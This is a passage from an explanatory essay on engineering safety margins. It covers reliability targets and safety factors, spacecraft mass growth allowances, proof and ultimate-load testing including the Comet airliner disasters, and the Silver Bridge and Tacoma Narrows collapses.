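The numerator is the cost of cutting the probability of failure by a factor of about 2.7. Suppose that reduction costs €10,000 for a building with a 50-year life whose collapse would cost €20 million. The best yearly probability of failure is then 10,000 / (50 × 20,000,000), or 1 in 100,000.

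*Target Reliability*, by the international structural safety committee JCSS, gives the same yearly value, a β of 4.2, for the most common design situation. The JCSS recommends lower targets where safety is expensive, as it often is for existing buildings and for earthquakes. This gives some support to the lower US earthquake target, though the US team had taken that target from existing practice. The economic method also requires someone to put a price on deaths, which the JCSS acknowledges is controversial.

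### Should probability replace safety factors?

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. They consider probabilistic analysis useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure helps. In most applications, however, they think there is too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure, and they regard safety factors as indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

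The two structures with a ratio of 1.5 show how much a calculated probability depends on assumptions about rare events. The comparison below keeps their means and standard deviations and changes only the assumed shape of the distributions. The lognormal distribution cannot go below zero. The Gumbel distribution, which engineers often use for extreme wind and snow, assigns a higher probability to very high loads than a bell curve does.

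| Assumed distributions | Structure A fails | Structure B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Normal strength and load | 3 in 100,000 | 2 in 100 |
| Lognormal strength and load | 12 in 100,000 | 3 in 100 |
| Normal strength, Gumbel load | 146 in 100,000 | 3 in 100 |

The choice of distribution hardly affects the result for the unsafe structure, but it changes the result for the safe one by a factor of nearly 50. Calculated probabilities are therefore least dependable for well-built structures, which fail only in the tails of the distributions. A is still safer than B in every row. For this reason, the National Bureau of Standards team called such probabilities "notional" and recommended them only for comparison. Engineers can make comparisons fairer by agreeing on the distributions beforehand, as the JCSS recommends in its chapter *Reliability*.

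Calculated failure probabilities leave out human error. The new EN 1990 states that it "does not make allowance for gross human errors" and leaves them to quality management. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reports that many studies blame human error for 60% to 90% of structural failures. If that is right, the true failure rate is between 2.5 and 10 times the rate from all other causes. Ren and colleagues also complain that investigators often stop once they have found someone's mistake, without asking what led to it, so the percentages may be inflated. A thicker beam may survive a small design mistake, but it doesn't make mistakes less common. Partial factors and a single overall factor both fail to account for human error, so it is more a reason to distrust the calculated probability than a reason to prefer the older method.

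Other omissions make the calculated risk too high. JRC lists sources of hidden safety that the calculations usually leave out. Designers often size a whole beam for its most heavily loaded section, round dimensions up and disregard the extra strength that steel gains as it stretches. Apart from failures caused by gross errors, structures seem to fail less often than the models predict.

Failure records are therefore a poor check on β. Köhler and colleagues point out that European countries have used three ways of combining loads for about 20 years, with average β values of 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48, and that nobody has reported more failures under the less demanding rules. But among 100,000 members, a β of 3.74 implies about 9 failures in 50 years and a β of 3.48 about 25. Hidden safety and human error could easily obscure a difference this small.

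Researchers also sometimes disagree on the calculated values. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes*, which covers a large range of designs, finds that average reliability is generally above the target, but Köhler and colleagues find it slightly below.

Ellingwood responds to such doubts, in his account for NIST, by arguing that judgement alone has become harder to defend. Setting factors by experience works while technology changes slowly and engineers can learn from failures. It works poorly for new materials and new kinds of structure, where engineers may not discover a mistake until something collapses. An explicit target also exposes inconsistencies. Nobody could have seen from the old permitted stresses that an inspected brick wall had a β of 7.4 and a steel beam in Los Angeles 1.5. Even if both numbers are wrong in absolute terms, a gap that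 wide gives a committee good reason to ask whether it intended the difference.

This is a strong case for using β to compare designs that engineers have modelled in the same way. It does not answer Doorn and Hansson's objection about dangers that have no meaningful probability, but the codes do not rely on β for those. Under the second-generation EN 1990, structures should be robust, meaning that an unforeseen event should not cause damage out of proportion to its cause. Most structures that follow the Eurocodes count as robust enough under this standard, though authorities can require additional measures for particular projects.

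## Allowances for mass and power growth in spacecraft and aircraft

US load rules multiply a building's own weight by only 1.2, because civil engineers can predict that weight well. Spacecraft engineers have more trouble predicting mass. They usually choose a launch vehicle years before they finish designing the spacecraft, and in the meantime their mass estimates tend to rise, because they discover parts they had left out or find that a box of electronics needs more shielding against radiation.

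Growth in one part also causes growth in others. Karpati, Hyde and colleagues, in *Resource Management and Contingencies in Aerospace Concurrent Engineering*, describe a telescope with an estimated mass of 1,000 kg, standing on struts that weigh 20% of what they support, or 200 kg. If the telescope grows to 1,250 kg, the struts have to grow to 250 kg, and so does any platform underneath. Adding a percentage to the finished total doesn't help, because the struts are still too weak for the heavier telescope. Karpati and colleagues recommend sizing each part for the mass its neighbours will probably reach.

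Some kinds of growth only make a spacecraft perform a little worse. For example, a spacecraft that is harder to turn than planned takes longer to point at its next target. Growth in mass is more serious, because a spacecraft that is too heavy for its launcher cannot reach its orbit.

### Expected and unexpected growth

Engineers start from the basic mass, which is their estimate of the design as it currently stands. They add a growth allowance for the increase they expect as the design matures, and the sum is the predicted mass. The margin is the gap between the predicted mass and the allowable mass, the most that the project permits the spacecraft to weigh:

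predicted mass = basic mass + growth allowance

mass margin (%) = (allowable mass − predicted mass) / basic mass × 100

In *Satellite Mass Growth*, MacKenzie and Burgess (2016) add a reserve above the allowable mass, held by the customer in case the customer changes what the spacecraft has to do. The launcher sets the hard limit on total mass.

The second formula comes from Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025). Under these rules, the engineer responsible for each component sets its growth allowance based on the type of hardware and how far the design has advanced. The margin covers "unknown unknowns", and the project holds it in a single pool for the whole mission. This pool can be smaller than the sum of separate margins because the subsystems are unlikely to all need extra margin at once. The Cassini mission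 to Saturn had an exchange, modelled on a stock market, where instrument teams could trade their spare resources.

### How the percentages shrink

As a design matures, its engineers have less left to discover, so the allowance falls. Doe (2024), in *Mass Properties Reporting*, a sample paper that uses simulated data, gives a typical schedule:

| Design maturity | Metal structure | Composite structure | Propulsion | Wire harness |
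|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimate | 25% | 35% | 20% | 30% |
| Layout drawings | 20% | 30% | 18% | 25% |
| Preliminary design | 10% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Final design | 3% | 8% | 3% | 10% |
| Several units built and weighed | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The harness allowance probably falls slowly because engineers cannot settle the length of a cable until they have placed the equipment at both ends.

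The main American standard is AIAA's *Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2015), known as S-120A. It includes an example of how much allowance and margin a whole spacecraft should have at each stage. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for ANSI/AIAA S-120A-2015, Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2018), a supplement for US military satellites, reproduces the example and adds lower margins for spacecraft that mostly reuse proven designs. To get a green grade, a project must exceed these values:

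| Stage | Growth allowance | Margin | Both together | Margin if over half the mass is proven design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to proceed | 15% | 15% | 30% | 8% |
| Preliminary design review | 12% | 9% | 21% | 5% |
| Critical design review | 7% | 5% | 12% | 3% |
| Design released for manufacture | 3% | 2% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Final | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A project with 13% or less in total at its preliminary design review gets a red grade. A small growth allowance early on also counts against a project, presumably because it suggests that the engineers are overconfident about an immature design.

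Goddard's own margins are similar. They start at 15% at the system requirements review, near the beginning of a project, and fall to 10% at the preliminary design review, 5% at the critical design review and 2% when engineers are ready to assemble the spacecraft.

### A budget through three reviews

Suppose a launcher can carry 320 kg to the required orbit and the spacecraft needs 40 kg of propellant. That leaves 280 kg for the dry spacecraft, to which the allowances and margins apply. The budget below uses Doe's percentages for the structure, harness and propulsion, and assumed values of 20%, 10% and 5% for electronics and instruments.

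| | Requirements review | Preliminary design review | Critical design review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal structure | 70 kg + 25% | 80 kg + 10% | 90 kg + 3% |
| Electronics and instruments | 90 kg + 20% | 100 kg + 10% | 120 kg + 5% |
| Wire harness | 15 kg + 30% | 18 kg + 20% | 24 kg + 10% |
| Propulsion hardware | 25 kg + 20% | 26 kg + 10% | 27 kg + 3% |
| **Basic mass** | 200 kg | 224 kg | 261 kg |
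| **Growth allowance** | 45 kg | 24.2 kg | 11.9 kg |
| **Predicted mass** | 245 kg | 248.2 kg | 272.9 kg |
| **Margin** | 35 kg (17.5%) | 31.8 kg (14.2%) | 7.1 kg (2.7%) |
| **Goddard's minimum** | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Between the first two reviews, the basic mass rises by 24 kg, but the predicted mass rises by only about 3 kg because the engineers had expected most of the increase. The basic mass then rises by another 37 kg. The growth allowance at the preliminary design review was only 24 kg and had to cover all growth until launch, so most of the new increase comes out of the margin. The spacecraft would still be light enough for its launcher, but it no longer meets Goddard's rule. To comply, the engineers would have to remove 5 to 6 kg from a nearly finished design.

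The percentages also depend on which mass the margin is divided by. Karpati and colleagues use the predicted mass, whereas Goddard's current rules use the basic mass. The first margin in the table, 35 kg, is 17.5% under Goddard's definition and passes the 15% rule, but it would fail under Karpati and colleagues' definition, which makes it 14.3%.

Goddard calculates power margins differently again, as a share of the power the spacecraft will still have at the end of its life. The minimum is 25% in the earliest studies and falls in steps to 5%. In those earliest studies, a spacecraft that engineers expect to use 300 watts therefore needs a supply that will still provide 400 watts at the end of its life, a third more than the estimate.

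### How much past missions grew

Freaner, Bitten and colleagues (2008), in *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs*, compared early estimates with the final mass and power of ten NASA missions launched between 2000 and 2007. These are the average increases since the start of preliminary design:

| | Preliminary design review | Critical design review | Launch | Standard deviation at launch |
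|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 19% | 31% | 43% | 19 points |
| Power | 17% | 31% | 42% | 38 points |

The usual guideline was to hold 30% in reserve, which would not have covered the average mission's growth. If growth follows a bell curve with this average and spread, about three missions in four would exceed 30%, and a project would need about 74% to be 95% sure of having enough. Ten missions are too few to fix these numbers precisely, but enough to cast doubt on the guideline. The 200 kg spacecraft in the example started with a generous 40% in allowance and margin, but with average growth it would reach 286 kg and be too heavy for its launcher.

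The standard covers mass growth better later in a project. From the preliminary design review to launch, the average mass rose by a further 20% (1.43/1.19), which S-120A's combined 21% would just have covered. After the critical design review, it rose by 9%, less than the combined 12%. The biggest shortfall is therefore at the start, when projects choose their launchers and set their budgets.

Growth varies widely between parts of a spacecraft. Instruments grew by 67% on average and in one case by 155%, while communications equipment grew by 6%. Growth can be even larger when measured from the first concept. NASA's STEREO mission, a pair of spacecraft that observe the Sun, began in 1997 as a design weighing 211 kg per spacecraft, including propellant. By launch, each weighed 630 kg and the mission had moved from a Taurus rocket to a Delta II. Some of this growth came from a change of plan,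 since the instruments had more than doubled in mass.

MacKenzie and Burgess found a similar pattern in 21 contracts for US military and intelligence satellites. They compared the growth of entirely new components with the allowances in the 2006 edition of the AIAA standard. For structures and mechanisms, the standard allowed 25%, but actual growth was 46% on follow-on contracts and 89% on contracts won in competition. Bidders have a reason to propose light designs, which may explain part of the gap. Wire harnesses were an exception, because the standard's 60% was more than enough on follow-on contracts. The comparison somewhat overstates the standard's shortfall, because the growth figures include requirement changes that the component allowances do not cover.

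Reusing old designs helped less than engineers had hoped. Of 181 components that were supposed to need no new design work, most changed, and most of those became heavier.

All these studies may underestimate growth because they leave out cancelled projects, which Karpati and colleagues say are almost always over their mass limits. But some growth is probably voluntary, since a team with mass to spare may use it for a better instrument. In that case, a larger allowance would cause some extra growth.

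Johnson Space Center (1976) reported that the Mercury spacecraft had grown by about 30% from its specified weight, Gemini by 18% and the Apollo command module by more than 50%. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center's *Reliable Method to Reason About Mass Growth* (2020) was still recommending that NASA require S-120A in its procurements and expand its database of past mass growth.

### When allowances pile up

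A project that starts with too large an allowance may give up useful instruments or pay for expensive lightweight materials it doesn't need. Several engineers can also unknowingly allow for the same uncertainty. Karpati and colleagues describe a radio engineer who adds 30% to the expected data rate and chooses a larger transmitter. The power engineer adds 30% to the transmitter's consumption, and the thermal engineer then enlarges the radiator that has to cool it. Three successive additions of 30% compound to about 120%.

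Stacking allowances is justified when growth in one part causes growth in the next, as when a heavier telescope needs heavier struts, but it is wasteful when the two are unrelated. For example, adding shielding to a box makes it heavier but doesn't increase its power use.

Temperature data suggest that some spacecraft carry more thermal margin than they need. Karpati and colleagues report that 209 sensors on seven Goddard missions read on average 16°C cooler than the worst case the engineers had designed for. Goddard requires a further 5°C of margin, which adds 0.3 to 0.7 kg of radiator for every 100 watts of heat, so excess thermal margin can contribute to a shortage of mass margin.

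### The F-35B

Weight is especially critical for an aircraft that lands vertically, because its propulsion system has to hold it up without help from the wings. In May 2004 a British defence minister told Parliament that the F-35B, the version of the F-35 fighter that can land this way, was some 3,300 pounds too heavy to perform as required with its thrust and drag at the time (Hansard, 2004). StrategyPage (2004) gives its target empty weight as 30,697 pounds, so the excess was about 11%. By comparison, raising a safety factor from 1.4 to 1.5 adds roughly 4% to the weight of the structure alone.

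In *Close-air support variant of Joint Strike Fighter too heavy*, Elliott reports that US Air Force Secretary James Roche called the excess weight predictable for a programme two years into an 11-year development. That is a weak defence, because a programme can budget for weight growth it can predict.

Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, assigned 550 engineers to the problem. According to Smithsonian Magazine, one team of independent reviewers expected them to remove at most two-thirds of the excess. The engineers exceeded that estimate. Lockheed Martin's *With Weight Issues Resolved, F-35 Focus Turns to Production* (2004) reports a cut of more than 2,700 pounds, about 80% of the minister's figure, along with more efficient propulsion and lower drag.

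The company also proposed adjusting the F-35B's performance requirements, according to FlightGlobal. The excess was the difference between the aircraft's weight and the most it could weigh and still meet those requirements, so easing them would reduce the excess without making the aircraft lighter.

FlightGlobal links the F-35's weight problem to a two-year delay and a $5 billion cost overrun. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The F-35, Ready for Prime Time?* describes delays of one to two years to the critical design review, first flight and entry into service.

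### Ships that grow in service

A ship keeps gaining weight after delivery as its owners add equipment, so naval designers include a second allowance for growth in service. They must also allow for the height of the ship's centre of gravity above the keel, which *U.S. Navy Surface Ship Weight and Kg Margins Revisited* calls KG. The higher the KG, the less readily a ship returns upright after heeling over. The US Navy set its first formal margins in 1963, basing them on engineering judgement. Ships take so long to build that the Navy needed 15 years to collect enough data for a statistical revision.

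MARAD's *NSMV Lightship Weight Estimate* (2017), for a US government training ship, includes a design margin and a service-life allowance. The design margin adds 6.6% to the estimated weight of the empty ship and 26 cm to the height of its center of gravity above the keel. The service-life allowance adds another 2.8% and 10 cm. If the ship's weight grew by 0.1% a year, the service-life weight allowance would last 28 years, but at 0.3% a year it would last about nine.

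The stability allowance could run out much sooner. New equipment weighing 1% of the empty ship, mounted 10 metres above its centre of gravity, would raise the KG by about 10 cm. That would use up the whole stability allowance but only a little over a third of the weight allowance. The owners could then add heavy equipment high on the ship only if they removed something else up there or put ballast near the keel.

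## Proof tests and overload tests

A proof test loads an article beyond its service load, and the article goes into use if it survives. In an ultimate-load test, engineers load a single specimen to the full strength the design requires, sometimes continuing until it breaks, and never put it into service. A proof test can expose a bad weld in an article people will depend on, but it does not show how much more load the article could have taken. Breaking a specimen measures the strength of a design and can uncover mistakes in the load calculation, but it cannot reveal a bad weld in the next article produced.

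Manufacturers generally proof-test every pressure vessel. Under the pressure-vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), they normally fill each finished vessel with water and raise the pressure to 1.3 times the maximum allowable working pressure. They use a higher test pressure if the metal will be weaker at its working temperature than it is during the test. Until 1999 the usual multiple was 1.5. Where water is impractical, they may test with gas at 1.1 times the maximum allowable working pressure.

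Water is safer than air for pressure tests because it hardly compresses, so a vessel that splits releases little energy. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) compares the bursting of an airliner cabin full of compressed air to the explosion of a 500-pound bomb. Such a burst would almost certainly destroy the evidence of where the failure began.

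### Testing an airliner to ultimate load

Aircraft makers usually load one complete airframe in stages. *QF 32 and the Airbus A380* (2012), a mailing-list discussion, summarises the European requirement: the structure must carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and ultimate load without failing. Three large airliners broke close to the required 1.5 times limit load, on one side or the other:

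| Aircraft | Year of test | Load at failure, as a multiple of limit load | Margin of safety | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 | 1995 | 1.54 | +0.03 | Wings |
| Airbus A380 | 2006 | 1.45 | −0.03 | Wing, between the engines |
| Boeing 777X | 2019 | 1.48 | −0.01 | Fuselage skin behind the wing |

Boeing's *777 Quality Information* reports that the 777 withstood its ultimate load. Engineers then increased the load until the wings snapped, according to AviationPros' *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test*. With the later 787, they stopped at 1.5 times the limit load and eased the load off, because broken composite wings could release unhealthy fibres into the air.

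The A380's wing broke in testing after the aircraft had already passed its limit-load test. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* reports that the wing had bent more than 24 feet and that European and American regulators would review the failure with Airbus before certifying the design. Airbus officials told AIN, in *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006), that the wing might need "some slight improvements". Airbus reinforced the wing, and both regulators certified the aircraft in December 2006.

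The 777X failed at 1.48 times limit load, when compression buckled the aluminium skin under the fuselage, just behind the wheel well, and the pressurised cabin burst. Boeing's first statement, quoted by Key.Aero, mentioned a depressurisation and a cargo door that blew out. The company confirmed the split fuselage in November, as Reuters reported in *Boeing 777X fuselage split during September stress test* (2019). In *777X Test Failure Split Fuselage*, AVweb expected Boeing to reinforce the area without repeating the whole test.

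Reinforcing the part that broke is reasonable, but the A380's wing failed at 1.45 times limit load, so the test couldn't show whether the next weakest part would have held to 1.5. Unless someone repeats the test, the evidence for that last 3% has to come from calculation, though the measurements taken up to 1.45 are a good check on the calculation.

Testing one specimen per design is also not enough to establish differences this small. If airframes built to the same drawings varied in strength with a standard deviation of 3%, a design with an average strength of 1.54 times limit load would still break below 1.5 in about one test in five. The 777 and the 777X may therefore have differed less in strength than their results suggest. Still, all three results show that the designers could predict strength to within a few per cent and had added little extra strength.

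### What a proof test reveals about cracks

In 1965 the engineers C. F. Tiffany and J. N. Masters suggested using proof tests to look for cracks. AFGROW's *Proof Test Determinations*, part of a handbook on designing aircraft to tolerate damage, says engineers first applied the method to rocket motor cases and tanks after many launch failures at Cape Canaveral. The US Air Force adopted the method because other inspection methods could not reliably find cracks that were nearly long enough to cause failure.

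The method depends on the stress intensity K, which measures how severely a crack concentrates stress at its tip:

K = Yσ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress in the part, a is the length of the crack and Y is a number that depends on the part's shape. The part breaks when K reaches the material's fracture toughness, Kc. Setting K equal to Kc gives the critical crack length in service, and replacing σ with 1.5σ gives the critical length in a test at 1.5 times the service stress:

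critical length in service = (1/π) × (Kc / Yσ)²

critical length in the test = (1/π) × (Kc / 1.5Yσ)² = critical length in service / 2.25

Any crack longer than 1/2.25, or 44%, of the length critical in service would have broken the part during the test. A part that survives has no crack longer than that. The same calculation gives the largest crack that other tests could leave behind:

| Test stress divided by service stress | Longest surviving crack, as a share of the length critical in service |
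|---|---|
| 1.1 | 83% |
| 1.3 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 44% |
| 2.0 | 25% |

The result holds even if the toughness is unknown, provided it is the same in the test as in service. It also assumes Y stays constant as the crack grows, which is often untrue. AFGROW's *Examples* includes a crack growing from the edge of a hole, where the stress is highest. A test at 1.5 times the service stress would break the part if the crack were longer than 0.0245 inches. By the same formula, the crack would become critical in service at about 0.19 inches, so any crack in a part that survives the test is at most 13% of the critical length. In a part where Y rises as the crack grows, the test would rule out less than the simple formula implies.

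### When to test again

A crack that survives a proof test can keep growing, so the test is valid only for as long as the largest crack that could pass it would take to become critical. AFGROW calculates this for a steel pressure vessel with a wall 0.4 inches thick. The owner fills the vessel to 2,000 psi five times a day and wants to test it once a year. Fatigue and corrosion would drive a crack 0.245 inches deep through the wall in one year, and a crack 0.20 inches deep in two years. For a safety factor of two on life, the owner needs a test that would break any vessel with a crack deeper than 0.20 inches.

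Guaranteeing two years, one of them in reserve, requires a test at about 1.59 times the operating pressure. A test at about 1.44 times would guarantee one year with nothing in reserve. The second year adds only about 10% to the test pressure because cracks grow slowly while they are small. In this vessel, a crack takes 319 days to deepen from 0.189 to 0.225 inches, but only 70 days to grow the last 0.048 inches.

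Testers can also find smaller cracks by chilling the part, since some steels are more brittle when cold. In the example of the hole, ruling out cracks longer than 0.05 inches takes a test stress of 1.23 times the service stress at room temperature, but only 1.08 times at −40°F (−40°C). Chilling hardly helps with aluminium, whose toughness barely changes with temperature, according to AFGROW's *Description of the Proof Test Method*.

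The best-known cold tests were on the F-111, an American bomber with pivoting wings. In 1969 one lost a wing because of a flaw in the steel that inspectors had missed. The Air Force began chilling the aircraft to −40°F and bending their wings upwards. This stretches the lower surface, where fatigue could make a flaw in the steel grow. The Air Force repeated the test after every 1,000 flight hours. The fleet had flown more than 100,000 hours by the time Buntin described the programme in *Concept and conduct of proof test of F-111 production aircraft*.

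To set such an interval safely, engineers assume that the metal is as tough as it could plausibly be during the test, because a tougher part can survive with a longer crack, and a longer crack becomes critical sooner. If the toughness is 10% higher than expected, the surviving crack can be 21% longer.

The Air Force has proof-tested major parts of an airframe only as a last resort, to keep aircraft flying until it could modify them, though AFGROW describes the F-111 as a notable exception. Proof tests work best on small components and brittle materials.

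### The Comet

The British company de Havilland relied heavily on testing for the Comet, the first jet airliner, because it knew the design went beyond earlier experience. The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time, and the pressure difference across its cabin wall, 8.25 psi, was about 50% greater than usual. British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times its working pressure without permanent deformation and not to break below twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2.5 times the working pressure and tested two sections of it to twice the working pressure.

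The company believed that a cabin undamaged by twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue in service. The Air Registration Board, which drew up Britain's airworthiness requirements, agreed.

The Comet began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952. Engineers soon began to realise that repeated pressurisation might wear out a cabin, and in June 1953 the Board proposed testing cabins with 15,000 cycles at somewhat more than the working pressure. The extra pressure was meant to allow for differences between cabins. De Havilland ran its own test that summer at the working pressure. It used the front test section, which had already been through one test at twice the working pressure and about 2,000 cycles at slightly above the working pressure. The section survived about 16,000 more cycles before the skin failed at the corner of a window.

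This looked ample, because the company wanted a cabin to last 10,000 flights and no Comet had yet made more than about 800. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the earlier overload might have lengthened the section's life, but he thought the result was good enough to allow for that.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. The airline suspended its Comet services while engineers made modifications against fire, vibration and other suspected causes. De Havilland's designers still thought the 18,000 test cycles had removed any doubt about the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples after only 900 flights, killing 21 people.

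The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre at Farnborough, then submerged the cabin of a whole Comet in a tank and repeatedly pressurised it with water while flexing the wings. The aircraft had already made 1,230 flights. The cabin burst at the corner of an escape-hatch window after the equivalent of another 1,830 flights. Measurements indicated that the stress at the edge of the skin there exceeded 40,000 psi at working pressure. De Havilland's calculated figure of 28,000 psi was an average over two or three inches of skin. Wreckage from the Elba crash showed fatigue at a bolt hole beside a window in the cabin roof.

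### Why the test section lasted so long

If the metal had stayed elastic, twice the working pressure would have raised the stress at the window corners to about 86,000 psi, some 30% more than the metal could bear. Instead, the corners stretched permanently, by too little to see. The skin around them stayed elastic and sprang back when the pressure was released, compressing the stretched metal. In later cycles the pressure first had to overcome this compression, so the corners were under less tension than those of a new cabin and took longer to crack.

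The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the test section's long life largely to this effect. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation called it at least a partial explanation, and a later experiment supports this more cautious view. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, tested another complete Comet fuselage under pressure but without wing loads. It was close to bursting at about 6,000 cycles, twice the life of the fuselage at Farnborough.

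| Cabin | Flights or cycles before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's section, overloaded first, pressure only | 18,000 |
| Complete fuselage, pressure only | about 6,000 |
| Complete fuselage, pressure and wing loads | 3,060 |
| Elba aircraft, in service | 1,290 |
| Naples aircraft, in service | 900 |

The overload may therefore account for a factor of about three, and the missing wing loads for another factor of two. Most of the rest could be chance, since nominally identical structures under such high stress can differ in life by a factor of nine, and the first crashes in a fleet tend to involve its weakest aircraft. This division is rough because the scatter is so large and each row has only one specimen.

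The Elba aircraft had also passed a proof test on 11 November 1953, when engineers pressurised it to 11 psi, or 1⅓ times its working pressure, after a door repair. By the simple crack formula, this ruled out only cracks longer than 56% of the critical length. The aircraft then flew another 474 hours, or roughly 170 flights at its average flight length. In the pressure-only experiment, cracks that the frame rivets did not stop took about 400 to 800 cycles to grow from when they were first seen to the point of failure. Cracks in the Farnborough fuselage grew about four times as fast, which would reduce this to between 100 and 200 flights. A crack small enough to survive the November test could easily have become critical by January.

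### When a passed test is good evidence

The tested article has to be the one that will enter service, or a close copy of it. De Havilland tested incomplete cabin sections, and the stiff bulkheads that closed their open ends may have changed the stress around nearby windows. From July 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests, which in practice meant building two test cabins, one for fatigue and one for strength.

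The test also has to be able to cause the kind of failure engineers are worried about. They learn little from a brief overload about damage that takes time or repeated loading to develop. When hydrogen became trapped in the landing-gear cylinders of the C-141 transport aircraft during refurbishment, the US Air Force held the cylinders under a steady load for 500 hours to give any cracks time to form and grow. The direction of the load can also matter. To look for cracks in the wings of the B-52D bomber, the Air Force bent them both down and up.

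Test loads should be at least as severe as the loads in service, and should include the smaller loads that are awkward to reproduce. Atkinson and colleagues concluded that the usual simplifications in fatigue tests tend to make a structure last longer than it would in service. They recommended reproducing flight and landing loads as faithfully as practical and allowing for whatever the test leaves out.

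Finally, the test must not make the specimen unlike the units in service. The overload strengthened de Havilland's test section against fatigue, but the Comets carrying passengers had never undergone the same overload. Engineers have sometimes overloaded structures deliberately to make them last longer, though the Comet inquiry saw obvious dangers in doing this to a pressure cabin.

The US Air Force had a similar problem when it tested the KC-135 tanker in 1962. The National Academies' *Aging of U.S. Air Force Aircraft* (1997) explains that the testers applied 90% of limit load every 200 simulated flights, to mark the crack surfaces so they could later trace how the cracks grew. These loads prolonged the specimen's life. The wing lasted 55,000 simulated hours, and the Air Force cautiously divided this by more than four to get a safe life of about 13,000. By the late 1960s, wings in service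 were cracking earlier than expected. In 1972 the Air Force ran a new test without the marking loads.

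## Structural failures that safety factors did not cover

A safety factor multiplies a calculated load, so it gives little protection to a part that nobody calculated or against a failure mode that nobody considered. The Comet's cabin could withstand a single large overload, but it could not withstand ordinary pressure repeated over a thousand flights. Four bridges and a pair of hotel walkways failed in other ways that their safety factors did not cover. Some of their engineers did not know about the danger, some knew but did not check for it properly, and some changed the design after the check.

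### Dangers that engineers did not foresee

The Silver Bridge carried a highway across the Ohio River between West Virginia and Ohio. Its deck hung from two chains of eyebars, which are steel bars with a hole at each end for the pins that link them. On 15 December 1967 the bridge collapsed in evening traffic, killing 46 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge* traces the collapse to a single eyebar that broke beside its hole.

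The crack that started the break was only 1/8 inch (3 mm) deep. Bennett and Mindlin (1973) concluded in *Metallurgical Aspects of the Failure of the Point Pleasant Bridge* that it was enough to break a section of 16 square inches because the local stress was high and the steel was not tough. Water could collect at the bottom of the hole, where manufacturing had left the steel under tension, according to the Open University's *The Failure of Eyebar 330*. Corrosion and stress together opened the crack over 40 years. Penn State's *Silver Bridge Point Pleasant Collapse* explains that when engineers designed the bridge, nobody knew this kind of steel could crack this way under such conditions.

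An ordinary strength calculation divides the force on a bar by the bar's area. A crack this small leaves nearly all of the area intact, so by that calculation the eyebar still had almost its full margin on the day it broke. A higher safety factor would have helped somewhat. By the simple crack formula used for proof tests, halving the stress makes the critical crack four times as long, so a bar twice as thick might have lasted until its crack was half an inch deep, but the crack would still have been growing where no inspector could see it.

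One broken eyebar brought down the Silver Bridge in 1967. The eyebars came in pairs, and when one broke, its partner slipped off the pin, according to BTW Media. STRUCTURE's *Silver Bridge Failure 1967 (aka Point Pleasant Bridge)* quotes the investigators' finding that collapse was then certain, because the towers stood on rocker seats and could not stay upright without the eyebar chains.

The West Virginia Department of Transportation's *Silver Bridge* describes a presidential task force that surveyed bridge safety nationwide. In 1968, Congress called for national inspection standards. Regular inspections find many defects, but a visual inspection would not have found the defect that caused the Silver Bridge to fail.

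The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart on 7 November 1940 in a wind of about 42 mph. Wind pressure rises with the square of wind speed, so this wind exerted less than a quarter of the pressure of a 90 mph wind. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints the conclusions of the federal board of inquiry, which found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces, including wind, that designers usually considered.

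Torsional flutter, a twisting motion that draws its energy from a steady wind, destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. According to Live Science's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapses, forcing a complete rethink in structural engineering*, a cable slipped at midspan and the deck began to twist. Twisting changed the angle at which the wind met the deck, so the deck absorbed more energy and twisted further. The wind at the site was too irregular, according to STRUCTURE, to support the popular explanation that gusts matched the bridge's natural rhythm.

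Extra strength is a poor defence against flutter. If each twist is 5% larger than the last, the twisting doubles in about 14 cycles, so a deck that could survive twice as much twisting would last only 14 cycles longer. At Tacoma, where the deck twisted 12 times a minute, that would be little more than a minute. In fact, the motion there levelled off at about 45 degrees each way, and the deck lasted roughly an hour. A stiffer deck, or one that lets the wind through, may never start to twist.

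Flutter was new to most bridge engineers, but wind had destroyed suspension bridges before. Griggs (2022) lists three, all well documented at the time. According to the federal board, designers had not realised that the forces that wrecked much shorter and lighter bridges could also affect one as large as Tacoma Narrows. The Bridge Failure Database's *Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge* attributes the collapse to limited knowledge. That is fair for flutter, but engineers had also neglected their predecessors' knowledge that wind could destroy suspension bridges.

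The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* describes an advisory board that studied the effects of wind on suspension bridges from 1942 to 1954, while the University of Washington tested designs in a wind tunnel. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has open trusses 33 feet deep instead of shallow solid girders, and deck gratings that let the wind pass.

### Known dangers that nobody checked properly

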